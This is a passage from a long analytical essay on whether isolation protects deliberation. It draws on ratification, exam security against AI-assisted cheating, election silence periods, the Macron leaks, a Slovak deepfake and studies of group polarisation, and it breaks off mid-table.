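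Egypt's foreign minister, Mohamed Ibrahim Kamel, believed Sadat had conceded far too much to please Carter, and resigned before the signing. If he was right, the isolation had mainly increased the host's influence. The privacy also led to a lasting dispute. Carter understood Begin to have promised, late one night, to build no new settlements in the West Bank during talks on Palestinian self-government. Begin said he had promised only a three-month pause, and there was no agreed record to settle it.

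### What ratification can and cannot repair

The Israeli parliament approved the agreement later that month, including the removal of the Sinai settlements. A closed process usually needs outside approval of this kind. The US Constitution could take effect only after elected conventions in nine of the thirteen states ratified it, and those conventions had the full text.

When a closed group wrongly rejects a proposal, ratification can correct the mistake. At Philadelphia the delegates rejected Mason's late proposal for a bill of rights, and its absence became one of the opposition's best arguments. Madison told Thomas Jefferson in October 1788 that he had never thought the omission "a material defect" and was anxious to add a bill of rights only because others wanted it so much. He then steered the amendments through the new Congress, and they took effect in 1791.

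Ratification also gives a text an authority that its drafters lack. In an 1821 letter, reprinted in *Madison, on Constitutional Interpretation*, Madison wrote that the Convention's debates "can have no authoritative character" in interpreting the Constitution. He thought the Constitution got its authority from the state conventions. This view makes the secrecy at Philadelphia easier to defend, but lawyers still wanted to know what the drafters had meant. According to *Madison's Notes of the Debates*, Chief Justice John Marshall wrote his great constitutional opinions without knowing that Madison had a detailed record.

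People who ratify a text usually have to accept or reject all of it. They can't choose an option that the drafters discarded, and they may not know that one clause was traded for another in private. They also can't speak for people who were excluded from both drafting and ratification, such as the enslaved people who had no vote on the clause that kept Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808.

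Ratification also brings back the outside influence that isolation is meant to exclude. Americans judged the Constitution amid a fierce newspaper campaign. If a panel drafted principles for AI systems without using AI and then put them to a public vote, some voters would ask a chatbot what to think of them.

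## Can supervised exams still keep outside help out?

Exam authorities try to prevent the kind of outside help that delegates to the Philadelphia Convention could seek every evening. They take away candidates' books and phones, watch them while they write, and punish those who get help anyway. No other institution tries to obtain unaided work so often or from so many people. Most of the methods are much older than AI, but a candidate can now hide a device that reads the question and supplies the answer.

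### Cells, searches and red ink

Imperial China chose many of its officials by examination for about 1,300 years, until the court abolished the system in 1905. By the eleventh century the Song dynasty had most of the safeguards that later dynasties relied on. Clerks covered the candidates' names and recopied their answers so examiners could not recognise the handwriting. Officials also locked the examiners in until they had finished marking.

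Under the Qing, the last dynasty, a candidate in the provincial examinations spent three sessions of roughly three days each in a tiny individual cell. Guards searched him for notes at the gate, and he brought his own food and bedding. The hall at Nanjing eventually had 20,644 cells. Candidates wrote in black ink, clerks copied their answers in red, and other clerks checked the copies against the originals.

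Cheating went on regardless. Candidates smuggled in miniature books and clothing covered with tiny writing, some of which survives, and others paid substitutes to take the exam for them. A candidate could also defeat the copying by bribing an examiner and agreeing with him on a few words to put at a certain point in the essay, since the clerks would copy those words too. After a scandal of this kind at the Beijing examination of 1858, the government executed the chief examiner, Bojun, one of the most senior officials in the empire.

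We can't tell from the surviving cribs and the scandals how common cheating was. But the two men got their phrase past the searches and the locked doors because they had agreed on it beforehand, much as a cardinal could carry a king's veto into the conclave.

### Locking up the people who write the questions

South Korea still isolates the people who set the questions for its university entrance exam, the Suneung. According to The Korea Times' *CSAT exam writers to be released after 40 days of isolation* (2026), about 500 writers and reviewers and 280 administrative staff entered an undisclosed building in the first half of October. They could not leave or use phones, tablets or Bluetooth earphones until the exam ended at 5.45 p.m. on 19 November. The main papers had gone to the printers earlier that month, but the writers also had to produce a complete second set in case a disaster forced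 a postponement. China also isolates the people who set its entrance exam, the gaokao, beforehand.

This confinement is meant only to keep the questions secret. The writers can hear the news, and they may even look up reference material on the internet, which a court would not allow a sequestered jury to do.

Still, Korea's practice shows that a state can keep several hundred adults away from home for weeks every year when it cares enough about the result. Each round takes about 31,000 person-days. However, the people confined are doing a job, and the secret stops mattering after a definite point.

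### Turning off a country's internet

A blunter way to protect an exam is to cut off the internet for everybody. In *Rising repression meets global resistance*, a report for the digital rights group Access Now, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) count 11 exam-related shutdowns in six countries in 2025. They count each exam period as one shutdown, however many times the connection is cut, and include blocks on single apps, such as Kenya's block on Telegram. Iraq's six shutdowns involved 36 nationwide cuts and another 16 in Iraqi Kurdistan.

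The practice continued in 2026. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026), a quarterly review by the internet company Cloudflare, lists ten internet cuts of about three and a half hours each in Sudan in April, and three of about 90 minutes each in Iraq in June.

The Internet Society (2025), a non-profit that campaigns against shutdowns, estimates that 24 hours offline costs Iraq about $4.2 million in lost output. At that rate, a 90-minute cut costs about $260,000. If all 36 nationwide cuts in 2025 lasted that long, they cost about $9.5 million in total. That is not a huge sum for a country of more than 40 million people, but almost none of them were sitting an exam. The estimate leaves out the harm to people who can't reach a relative or a doctor.

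It isn't clear whether internet shutdowns during exams reduce cheating at all, according to Cloudflare's *Q3 2023 Internet disruption summary* (2023). They may do more to stop papers leaking than to stop candidates getting help. In August 2026 Iraq scheduled its cuts between 6.20 and 7.10 in the morning, and the communications minister, Mustafa Sanad, promised a digital system that would remove the need for shutdowns by ending the central distribution of papers, according to the Internet Society (2026). Secure delivery may not end the shutdowns, though. Syria adopted encrypted delivery in 2021 and was still cutting off the internet nationwide during exams four years later (Access Now, 2025).

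Some governments have found narrower methods. In 2025 Jordan blocked nine messaging apps for about 90 minutes a day by cutting service from a few mobile masts near exam centres, but left calls and texts working. Several Arab states began abandoning exam shutdowns in 2026 to avoid heavy economic losses, according to Euronews' *امتحانات بلا حجب* (2026).

### Searching half a million candidates

Before South Korea's college entrance exam, the Suneung, in November 2026, the top scorer in the national licensing exam for tax accountants had admitted cheating with a miniature camera and generative AI, according to *Students resentful of chaos caused by AI cheating fears* (Park, 2026). A camera can send the question out of the room without the candidate typing anything, and an earphone can bring back the answer.

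The government responded with clothing checks, supervisors in the corridors and three nationwide emergency alerts, which would make hidden phones sound. It also stationed extra invigilators at every site to look for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals. More than half a million people sat the exam, according to The Korea Herald's *Over half million students take Suneung amid AI cheating concerns* (2026). Jung (2026), in *98 CSAT test-takers caught in cheating crackdown*, gives the education ministry's provisional count that evening:

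| How the candidates came to notice | Number |
|---|---|
| Phone exposed by an emergency alert | 49 |
| Device found in other checks, two of them by Wi-Fi monitoring | 44 |
| Suspected of actually using a device to cheat | 5 |

That is fewer than one candidate in 5,000, and most of the 98 may simply have forgotten to hand over a phone. Of the five suspected cheats, one had smart glasses, one had a miniature camera and wireless earphones, one photographed the paper and two used phones in the toilets.

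Nobody can say how many others escaped detection. The alert at 8.30 in the morning exposed 31 phones, and two more alerts in the afternoon exposed another 18. Those 18 candidates either had their phones switched off at first or carried them through six hours of supervision. An alert also would not expose a pair of glasses with no mobile connection of its own. England's official statistics likewise count only the malpractice that was detected. For years the exams regulator, Ofqual, has listed phones and similar devices as the most common kind of malpractice by candidates, but phones are also among the easiest things to detect.

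Honest candidates bear much of the burden of these checks. Park interviewed a student who worried about his horn-rimmed glasses. The alerts sounded for everyone, and President Lee Jae Myung told officials to consider giving candidates extra time if the noise was seriously disruptive, according to *CSAT anti-cheating measures draw more ridicule than reassurance* (Jung, 2026). The government also proposed rewards of at least 100 million won, about $75,000, for people who report cheating. Anyone caught cheating faces a ten-year ban and possible prosecution, according to CNA's *South Koreans sit key college exam mired in cheating scandal* (2026).

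### Switching off the chatbots

China has tried to stop outside help at its source. During the gaokao of June 2025, which about 13.4 million people took, the country's main AI companies disabled the features that let a user photograph a question and get an answer. Fortune (2025) reports that when someone uploaded a test paper, Alibaba's Qwen displayed a message that the service was frozen during exam hours, and ByteDance's Doubao rejected the picture as "not in compliance with rules".

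Some filters were cruder than others. City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) reports that Doubao would still identify a landscape, while Moonshot's Kimi refused every image. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reports that the restrictions also inconvenienced some university students who had no connection with the gaokao but wanted to use the same tools that week.

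The companies did the same in 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reports that they would block photo-solving only during exam hours and keep answering everyday questions. Homework apps for younger pupils would also restrict their answers. It is less clear who ordered the restrictions. In late May, Baidu and iFlytek said they had received no instructions, although iFlytek expected all the large models to be limited in some way.

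Chinese exam centres already ban phones, jam signals and use AI to spot suspicious behaviour. The AI companies' switch-off adds a second barrier in case a phone gets past these measures. Some people in China asked online why the companies needed to do anything more, and others replied that ordinary supervision could no longer keep up with hidden devices and fast AI. Both could be right, since a measure that stops only a few cheats may be worth having when 13 million people compete for places and the AI companies bear most of the burden.

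But several Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a switch-off doesn't affect a copy running on an accomplice's computer. A switch-off also depends on a small number of companies agreeing to act together, and on exam questions being easy to recognise, as a printed geometry problem is. A question about what children owe their parents is harder to recognise as part of a deliberation because anyone could ask it, so a similar switch-off during a deliberation about values would probably have to cover far more than a single feature.

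### Judging the text afterwards

When nobody watches students work, examiners have to infer from the finished text how the students wrote it. In a 2024 study, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading tested how well this works. They invented 33 psychology students and submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4, without telling the markers. The markers raised no concerns about 94% of the submissions, and the invented students got better grades on average than the real ones.

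Software can do better than that, but accuracy varies widely between detectors. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly classed 61% of the essays as AI-written, although they made few mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Two years later Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that Pangram, a commercial detector, made almost no errors of either kind, while an open-source one still misjudged a large share of human writing. Some detectors therefore work well now, but students have no way of knowing whether their university bought one of them.

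Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations if few people cheat. Write p for the share of essays that AI wrote, s for the share of those that the detector catches, and f for the share of human essays that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged essays that are innocent is then

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If AI wrote 10% of the essays, about one in eleven flagged students is innocent. If AI wrote only 2%, more than a third of the flagged students are innocent.

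A perfect detector of AI-written text would still miss a student who asks a chatbot for an argument, closes the laptop and writes it out in her own words. Missing this kind of help matters little in a typing test but a great deal when people are giving their own views. Supervision provides stronger evidence for the period it covers, because an invigilator who watched her all afternoon would know that she had not asked anyone for help in that time.

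Many institutions have therefore gone back to supervised rooms. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024) suggests that courses which mainly test factual knowledge should perhaps return to traditional in-person exams, because language models do so well on such material. The ACCA, a large international accountancy body, announced in December 2025 that it would end most remote exams in March 2026, having concluded that cheating was developing faster than its safeguards. Some American universities have returned to handwritten exams. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that sales of blue books, the booklets in which students write exam answers, had risen 80% in two years at the University of California, Berkeley.

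### Practice with a chatbot, test without one

Supervising an exam can show that a candidate had no help during it, but not how she prepared. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues measured how much preparation can matter.

Researchers ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took a closed-book test without AI. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in how they practised. One group used books and notes. Another also had "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model,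 GPT-4, but gave hints and was instructed not to reveal the answer.

| Group | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Unaided test score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

These percentages are relative to the average score of the pupils who had only books and notes. Pupils with GPT Base often asked it for the answer, and the researchers think they used it as a crutch. In surveys, these pupils did not think it had reduced their learning, though it had, and pupils with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the test.

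Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to AI today. GPT-4 got the practice problems right only about half the time, and current models would do better. The tutor version had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so it was more accurate as well as less likely to give away answers, and the comparison doesn't show which difference protected its users. A model that always gave the right answer might teach more, or it might be even more tempting to copy from.

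The test also came at the end of the same session, so it shows that pupils learned less from an hour of practice, not that they lost any ability they already had.

Later work mostly supports the main result. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without. FutureEd, an American education think tank, describes similar findings in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026. One of its researchers, Rismanchian, fears a general "cognitive surrender" that extends to writing and science.

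Other studies found that AI helped learners. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), 274 people worked on mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Those with ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, compared with under 2% for those without help. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) reports that AI can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning when its designers prevent it from supplying answers.

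Together, these findings suggest that people learn less when the AI does the work for them, and can learn more when it makes them do the work themselves. In both cases, taking the AI away for the exam doesn't undo its effect on what they learned. Every pupil in the Turkish experiment took the test under the same conditions, without a chatbot, but their scores still depended on whether they had practised with one an hour earlier.

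### No answer key

This is acceptable for a school, and even useful. A teacher wants to know what the pupil can do now, and both of them can learn from a poor result that the practice went badly. The test can reveal the harm because mathematics problems have correct answers.

Deliberation about values has no answer key of that kind. If researchers repeated the experiment with citizens discussing a moral question, they could measure how far a chatbot shifted people's views, but they couldn't score the shift as 17% worse. They could check whether people had their facts right, or could explain their reasons and answer objections. Even if someone passed those checks, the researchers wouldn't know whether the chatbot had taught her or merely swayed her.

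The incentives differ too. An exam candidate can gain a university place or a licence by cheating, so the authorities have to assume that some will try. A citizen on a panel gains almost nothing by passing off a chatbot's opinion as her own. She might do it to save effort or to sound more articulate in front of strangers, but a request not to would probably deter her more easily than someone trying to get into medical school. Panels may therefore need far less searching and jamming than exams. However, a panel member who consults a chatbot to think more clearly doesn't feel that she is cheating, and she has no reason to hide it or to stop unless the organisers explain why it matters.

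Exam rules also forbid candidates from talking to one another, because each script has to be one person's work. Deliberation requires panel members to listen to one another and be open to changing their minds, so a single member who consulted a chatbot the evening before can pass its arguments on to everyone else.

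## Do silence periods before elections work when the campaign stays online?

Silence periods cover far more people than any exam, but they don't isolate anybody. On the eve of an election in France or India, a voter can still read what she likes, talk to anyone and ask a chatbot about the candidates. The law is meant to reduce what reaches her by restricting campaigners, and sometimes journalists and pollsters. This was reasonable when campaigners needed a hall, a printing press or a television station to reach a large audience.

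### What the laws forbid

India's silence period covers the 48 hours before the polls close. Section 126 of the Representation of the People Act 1951 bars public meetings and processions about the election. It also bars displaying in a polling area any "election matter", meaning anything intended or calculated to influence the result. According to Nyaaya, an Indian legal information website, offenders can go to prison for up to two years.

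France starts its silence at midnight on Friday for a Sunday vote. From then on, nobody may hand out leaflets, hold an election meeting, make bulk calls to voters or send campaign messages electronically, according to La Vie Communale's *La propagande électorale*, published before the local elections of March 2026. A separate ban on opinion polls ran from midnight on Friday to 8 p.m. on Sunday for the second round of the 2022 presidential election, according to the Commission des sondages (2022), which regulates French polling. Until 2002 the ban on polls lasted a week, which France's highest civil and criminal court found violated freedom of expression.

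Other countries have extended their rules to cover the internet. Singapore bans "fresh" advertising, online or on paper, from the eve of the vote, and its Elections Department applies the ban to everyone, not only candidates. In Cyprus, the silence before the May 2026 parliamentary election covered social media, apps and the wider internet. Cyprus Mail's *Election campaigning ends ahead of Sunday's parliamentary vote* (2026) also reports that nobody could publish any news item or announcement without approval from the official running the election.

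Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, dropped the country's ban on election-day campaigning everywhere except inside polling places, in a law that took effect in January 2020. According to ERR News' *Riigikogu reverses ban on Election Day political ads*, the government gave two main reasons. The first was that the ban treated voters unequally, since 39.3% of voters in the March 2019 election had voted early, while campaigning was still legal. The second was that so much advertising had moved online that removing it for a day was impractical. The chairman of the committee that handled the bill gave the same reasons in ERR News' *Riigikogu committee backs repealing outdoor political advertising ban*.

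The United States could not have a general silence period without overturning *Mills v. Alabama* (1966). On election day in 1962, James Mills, a newspaper editor in Birmingham, Alabama, published an editorial urging people to vote for a new form of city government. The state prosecuted him under a law against election-day campaigning, and the Supreme Court held that the law violated the freedom of the press. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), however, the Court upheld a Tennessee ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. The main opinion relied on the long history of intimidation and fraud at the polls rather than on a need for quiet thought. Such bans cover only campaigning near the polls, so a voter queuing there can still watch campaign advertisements on her phone.

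### Time to think and time to reply

Governments usually defend silence periods by arguing that voters need time to reflect. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, describes the period in its *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe* as a chance to "absorb and digest" the campaign and choose without pressure. The other common defence is that silence prevents last-minute claims that nobody has time to answer.

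These aims can conflict. Alabama defended its law as a protection against last-minute charges. Justice Hugo Black replied in *Mills* that the law let people make charges until the last minute of the day before the election, then made it a crime to answer them on election day, the only day when an answer could help. Any deadline has this defect, because somebody can always attack just before it.

France tries to address this by also barring candidates from raising a new point of controversy so late that their opponents can't usefully reply before the campaign ends. In a 2015 case that La Vie Communale cites, the country's highest administrative court held that the rule can apply even when no candidate was responsible for spreading the material. The rule makes sense for a local election, where a judge can examine a late leaflet afterwards and annul the result if the leaflet made a difference.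 Annulment does much less to deter an anonymous hacker abroad, who isn't running for a seat.

### The campaign that nobody needs to repeat

Most members of the Council of Europe have silence periods, but the most serious objection to them comes from the Council's own advisory body, the Venice Commission. Its *Principles for a Fundamental Rights-Compliant Use of Digital Technologies in Electoral Processes* (2020) points out that a ban on campaigning the day before the vote clashes with the nature of the internet. Speeches, videos and advertisements from the whole campaign stay available without any party having to act.

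The Commission compares old web pages with election posters, which also stay up on the last day. Removing every poster at once would be impossible, and nobody has ever proposed it, so the Commission thinks the internet has made an old problem larger. It doesn't conclude that silence is pointless, and still thinks that sending bulk emails and text messages or placing more advertisements on the eve of the vote would defeat the purpose of the law.

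French law makes a distinction similar to the one Singapore makes with the word "fresh". In a 2014 reply to a member of parliament, published as the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 39161*, the interior ministry explained that a website may stay online during the silence period, and that the courts forbid only changes that amount to a new message. The distinction is practical because an official can check when somebody posted a page, but it only stops the campaign from growing, and voters can still see what is already online.

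The comparison with posters also fails when software chooses what people see. A poster stays on its wall, but a recommendation system can show a three-week-old video to a million people on the morning of the vote without anyone posting anything new.

Romania's 2024 presidential election showed how much recommendation systems may matter. Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist, won the first round after a TikTok campaign with opaque funding, and the authorities later cancelled the election. Calabrese and Müller, in *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy around the World*, report that the campaign's advertisements lacked the political labels Romanian law required, and that researchers found the platform's recommendations heavily biased towards Georgescu. In a survey, 73% of respondents recalled seeing a lot of content about him. TikTok denied the bias and said the research did not reflect what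 its users really saw. The evidence covers the weeks before the vote, not the silence period, but a rule against new messages would not have stopped the platform from recommending old ones.

### Who is out of reach

Private messages are harder to police than public posts because officials usually can't see them, and most people would not want them to. Singapore exempts personal political views that individuals send one another without payment, and the Venice Commission contrasts ordinary conversation on the eve of a vote with anonymous chains of text messages. But a message forwarded by a hundred thousand people can reach as many voters as an advertisement, even if each sender is only talking to friends and family. Calabrese and Müller list encrypted messaging among the gaps in European election rules.

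Foreign publishers are a much older problem. In 1997, when France still banned publishing polls in the week before a vote, a Swiss newspaper put French polls on its website, where anyone in France could read them. During the 2012 presidential election, French Twitter users shared early results in code, with Dutch cheese standing for François Hollande and Hungary for Nicolas Sarkozy, whose father was Hungarian. The Venice Commission's report on electoral law says that many breaches of silence now come from websites outside the voting country. It also names Cyprus, Malta and Ukraine as countries where people do not always respect the silence, particularly on social networks. Cyprus's broad wording of 2026 is therefore better evidence of what the law requires than of what people do online.

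India holds large elections in phases, so one region may be in its silence period while another is still campaigning. The Leaflet, an Indian legal publication, gives the example of a post from Mumbai that influences voters in Mussoorie, some 1,400 kilometres away. Extending the silence period to Mumbai would restrict voters whose own polling day is weeks away.

India's Election Commission applies the silence to advertisements on social media but has exempted posts by individual users. An influencer with a million followers counts as an individual user, even if a party has secretly paid for the post. The Leaflet proposes silencing only those who are paid, which would leave others free to share their opinions. The proposal is fair, but investigators would have to prove the payment, and they are unlikely to do so within 48 hours.

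Chatbots don't fit these laws. Suppose a voter asks on polling day which candidate would do more for renters. The chatbot writes a new answer, which looks like the kind of new message that French law forbids on a website. But the answer goes to one person, who asked for it, and no candidate commissioned it. In that respect, using a chatbot is like asking a well-read neighbour, which no silence law forbids. However, one company's model may be answering the same question for millions of people. The Venice Commission similarly noted in 2020 that a biased ranking of search engine results can shift undecided voters, and that existing rules may not cover it.

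For its 2026 general elections, Brazil adopted a silence rule specifically for AI, which bans publishing or paying to promote AI-altered content from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after the polls close. The rule covers AI content made by campaigns, but voters can still ask chatbots about the election. AI companies could choose to turn off political answers during the silence period, much as Chinese companies stop their AI tools from solving photographed problems during the gaokao, the national college entrance exam. Google already did something similar in 2024, when it restricted its Gemini chatbot's answers about elections. The benefit would be small at present if other countries resemble the United States, where few adults use chatbots for election information. A filter that blocked too much would also stop people from finding out where to vote.

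### The Macron emails

The best-known test of a silence period came in the French presidential election of 2017. Late on Friday 5 May, two days before the second round between Emmanuel Macron and the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen, somebody published about nine gigabytes of data from Macron's campaign. The campaign called the operation "massive and coordinated" in a statement that, according to the Taipei Times (2017), came only minutes before the silence began. After that, it could not campaign against the leak until the polls closed.

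International Business Times' *French media warned reporting on Macron Leaks hacked emails* (2017) reports that the French electoral commission told the media not to publish the hacked emails' contents and reminded them that doing so during the 44-hour blackout could lead to criminal charges.

Twitter users carried on regardless. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab counted 47,000 retweets of the hashtag #MacronLeaks in less than four hours, according to the German broadcaster DW. A blog hosted by the London School of Economics examined the links that people shared with the hashtag. Mainstream news sites would normally be among the most common, but here people were sharing fringe outlets and a blog post about the hashtag itself. On 6 May a post on an American pro-Trump forum, headed "FRENCH MEDIA IS SHUT DOWN. WE'RE NOT", offered French readers five accusations to spread against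 Macron. Jeangène Vilmer's *The Macron Leaks Operation* quotes the post's advice to discourage Macron's supporters from voting rather than argue openly for Le Pen.

So the silence restrained the people best placed to check the documents, while anonymous accounts abroad could say what they liked. But the law also kept the leak off French television and front pages for the last day of the contest, and Macron probably gained more from that than he lost by being unable to reply. Twitter users did some of the replying for him. The disinformation researcher Ben Nimmo told Snopes (2017) that by Saturday the most popular tweets with the hashtag either mocked the leak or criticised the people spreading it.

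Macron won with 66.1% of the vote, and Le Pen lost by more than the polls had predicted. Jeangène Vilmer concludes that the operation did not change the result. According to the Atlantic Council's *How to weather a hack*, he credits preparations by the government and the campaign, and mistakes by the leakers. The documents also seem to have been mostly mundane. The law does not fully explain the press's restraint, since most French outlets still said little about the contents after the blackout ended. *Le Monde* had said it would investigate first and not let anonymous actors set its timetable.

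None of this shows how the silence would have worked in a close race with a damaging document. Voters would have chosen without hearing about a genuine document from the press, and they might have seen a forged one on their phones without hearing a proper rebuttal.

### The Slovak recording

Slovakia came nearer to that situation in 2023. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September, at about the time the 48-hour silence began, a faked recording appeared online. In it, AI-generated voices of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the vote. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that it spread through social networks and chain emails and that tens of thousands of people heard it. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posted it on Telegram,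 where he had more than 10,000 followers.

The silence period made it harder for politicians and the media to debunk the recording widely, but it didn't prevent a reply. Šimečka and Tódová both immediately denied that the conversation had taken place, and several fact-checking organisations confirmed that the recording was fake, according to the International Press Institute (IPI). The audio was poor and unconvincing. The people hardest to reach were probably those who had received it by email from someone they trusted, and a normal day of television coverage probably wouldn't have reached all of them either.

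Progressive Slovakia came second to Robert Fico's party, Smer, and some foreign coverage blamed the recording. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) says a digitally altered video "swung" the election, but the evidence doesn't support this. Smer won by about 148,000 votes, so around 74,000 people would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer because of what they heard. If the recording's audience was in the tens of thousands, that could easily be nearly all of it. However, nobody has counted the chain emails, and some listeners may have stayed home instead of switching.

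The recording can't explain the difference between the count and the two exit polls that had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. That difference made the result look like a sudden swing, but exit pollsters question people who have just voted, so anyone the recording persuaded would already have been persuaded when polled.

Researchers disagree too. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* claims that such material played a key role in galvanising disenchanted voters, but describes its analysis as speculative because data is lacking. *Beyond the deepfake hype*, a commentary in a Harvard journal on misinformation, instead stresses conditions that had made Slovak voters receptive to pro-Russian disinformation before the recording existed. The second explanation seems better, and a two-day silence could not have changed those conditions.

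### India's enforcement in 2026

India has tried to enforce its election rules online on a large scale. In the spring of 2026, four states (Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu and West Bengal) and the territory of Puducherry elected new assemblies. The Election Commission of India reported in a press note dated 19 April, *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), that officials had acted on more than 11,000 social media posts and links since it announced the elections on 15 March.

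That figure covers every kind of breach, not only breaches of the silence. The officials were looking for violations of the campaign code of conduct, threats to public order and false stories about the voting process. "Acted on" includes removing posts, opening police cases and publishing clarifications or rebuttals. Most of those five weeks fell outside any area's 48 hours of silence. The Commission restates the silence rule in the same note but gives no breakdown of the figure.

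The Commission also required platforms to act on misleading or unlawful AI-generated material within three hours of being notified, and campaigns to label any AI-generated content they used. Material can still spread widely before that deadline, which runs only from when somebody notifies the platform. The Macron hashtag gathered most of its 47,000 retweets in about three hours. Compliance with the labelling rule was patchy, and fact-checkers found at least 19 unlabelled AI-generated election videos circulating between January and April.

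Ordinary complaints moved faster. Members of the public sent in 323,099 through the Commission's app by 19 April, and officials resolved about 96% of them within 100 minutes. This shows that India can process complaints quickly, but not that the decisions were right or that people reported most violations. Fast processing also doesn't address material that circulates before the rules apply. Monitors in Assam reported that an operation using AI-generated content had been running for months before the official campaign began.

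### What is known about votes

There seem to be hardly any studies of whether campaign silence changes turnout or how people vote. The effect is hard to measure because a national law usually applies to everyone at once, leaving no comparison group. Estonia's elections of 2019 and 2023 can be compared because it repealed its silence period between them, but much else happened in those years, including a pandemic and a war nearby.

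Researchers know more about polls. Some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had revealed the winner. A 2005 reform moved their vote to Saturday, and Guadeloupe, Martinique and French Polynesia were still voting a day early in 2022. In *Exit polls, turnout, and bandwagon voting* (2015), Morton, Muller and colleagues used the change to estimate that knowing the exit polls had cut turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to back the expected winner.

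This is good evidence for keeping results secret until everyone has voted, but weaker evidence for banning ordinary polls, which leave the outcome open. Bursztyn and colleagues found that polls showing a close contest raised turnout in Swiss referendums, especially where newspapers covered the polls heavily. A ban on polls might therefore raise turnout in a one-sided election and lower it in a tight one.

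A silence period could help late deciders most, and there can be enough of them to decide a close election. AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, reported in its review of the 2016 presidential election that about 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the final week. Those in Wisconsin favoured Donald Trump by nearly 30 points, which works out to a net gain of almost four points in a state he won by less than one.

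But a week is much longer than most silence periods, so many of these people would have decided before one began. Some had probably been leaning towards Trump for months, and they were relying on memory to say when they had decided. Even those who decided on the last day may have been weighing what they had heard weeks earlier. If the effects of campaign messages fade quickly, a day or two of silence might slightly weaken those of the most recent ones, but nobody has measured this for a silence period.

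A growing number of people vote early, before a silence period could help them. In Estonia's 2023 election, 51% of votes were cast online, and online voting closed the evening before election day. More than half the voters had therefore made their choice while the campaign was still under way, before the country's former silence period would have begun.

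## Do isolated groups judge better?

There is no good evidence that isolating a group improves its judgment, because neither sequestered juries nor silence periods offer a fair comparison. The useful evidence comes from experiments in which researchers put small groups in closed rooms, controlled who was in each group and what they heard, and measured what changed. But none of these experiments compared isolated groups with similar groups that went home.

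### What a closed door changes

Isolation can improve a decision by keeping out bad information. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries and found that pretrial publicity and inadmissible evidence consistently affect verdicts. A juror who never hears of an excluded confession can't be swayed by it. But isolation also keeps out good information, such as a correction to a figure in the group's briefing.

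Isolation also stops outsiders from correcting the group's mistakes. The legal scholar Sunstein (2009) argues that members of a separated group can dismiss what outsiders know and believe, so nothing interrupts their drift towards an extreme. But some outsiders are mistaken or have something to sell, and a group is better off without their corrections.

Finally, isolation shuts people in with each other, so each member has more influence on the rest. This can help people who would otherwise stay quiet. Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund point out in *Talking with like-minded people* that people who cope badly with political disagreement may find it easier to take part among those who share their views. But such a group risks hearing only one side.

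### When everyone leans the same way

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes a 2005 experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens met in ten groups, mostly of six people. Half the groups came from Boulder, a mainly liberal city, and half from conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples, and a treaty on global warming. Participants gave their opinions privately before and after the discussion. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative. For example, the conservatives went from roughly neutral on the climate treaty to firmly against it.

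Psychologists call this group polarisation. After talking, group members end up further in the direction they already leaned. One explanation is that they hear mostly arguments for their own side, including some new ones. Another is that they adjust their views so that the others will think well of them. The private answers in Colorado moved too, so people were not merely being polite. But the experiment had only ten groups and none that mixed liberals with conservatives, so it can't show how much of the shift came from like-mindedness.

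*Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä 2013; final version 2015) tested mixed groups as well as like-minded ones. The researchers surveyed people around the Finnish city of Turku about immigration, scored their answers from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive), and left out people near the middle. In spring 2012, 207 people came for a day of discussion. The researchers randomly assigned them to like-minded groups or to mixed groups with four people from each side. Everyone heard a briefing on basic facts, and each group had a moderator and written rules about respecting others' opinions, justifying one's own and staying open to different views. A control group of 369 people only filled in surveys.

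| Participants | Score before | Score after | Change | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
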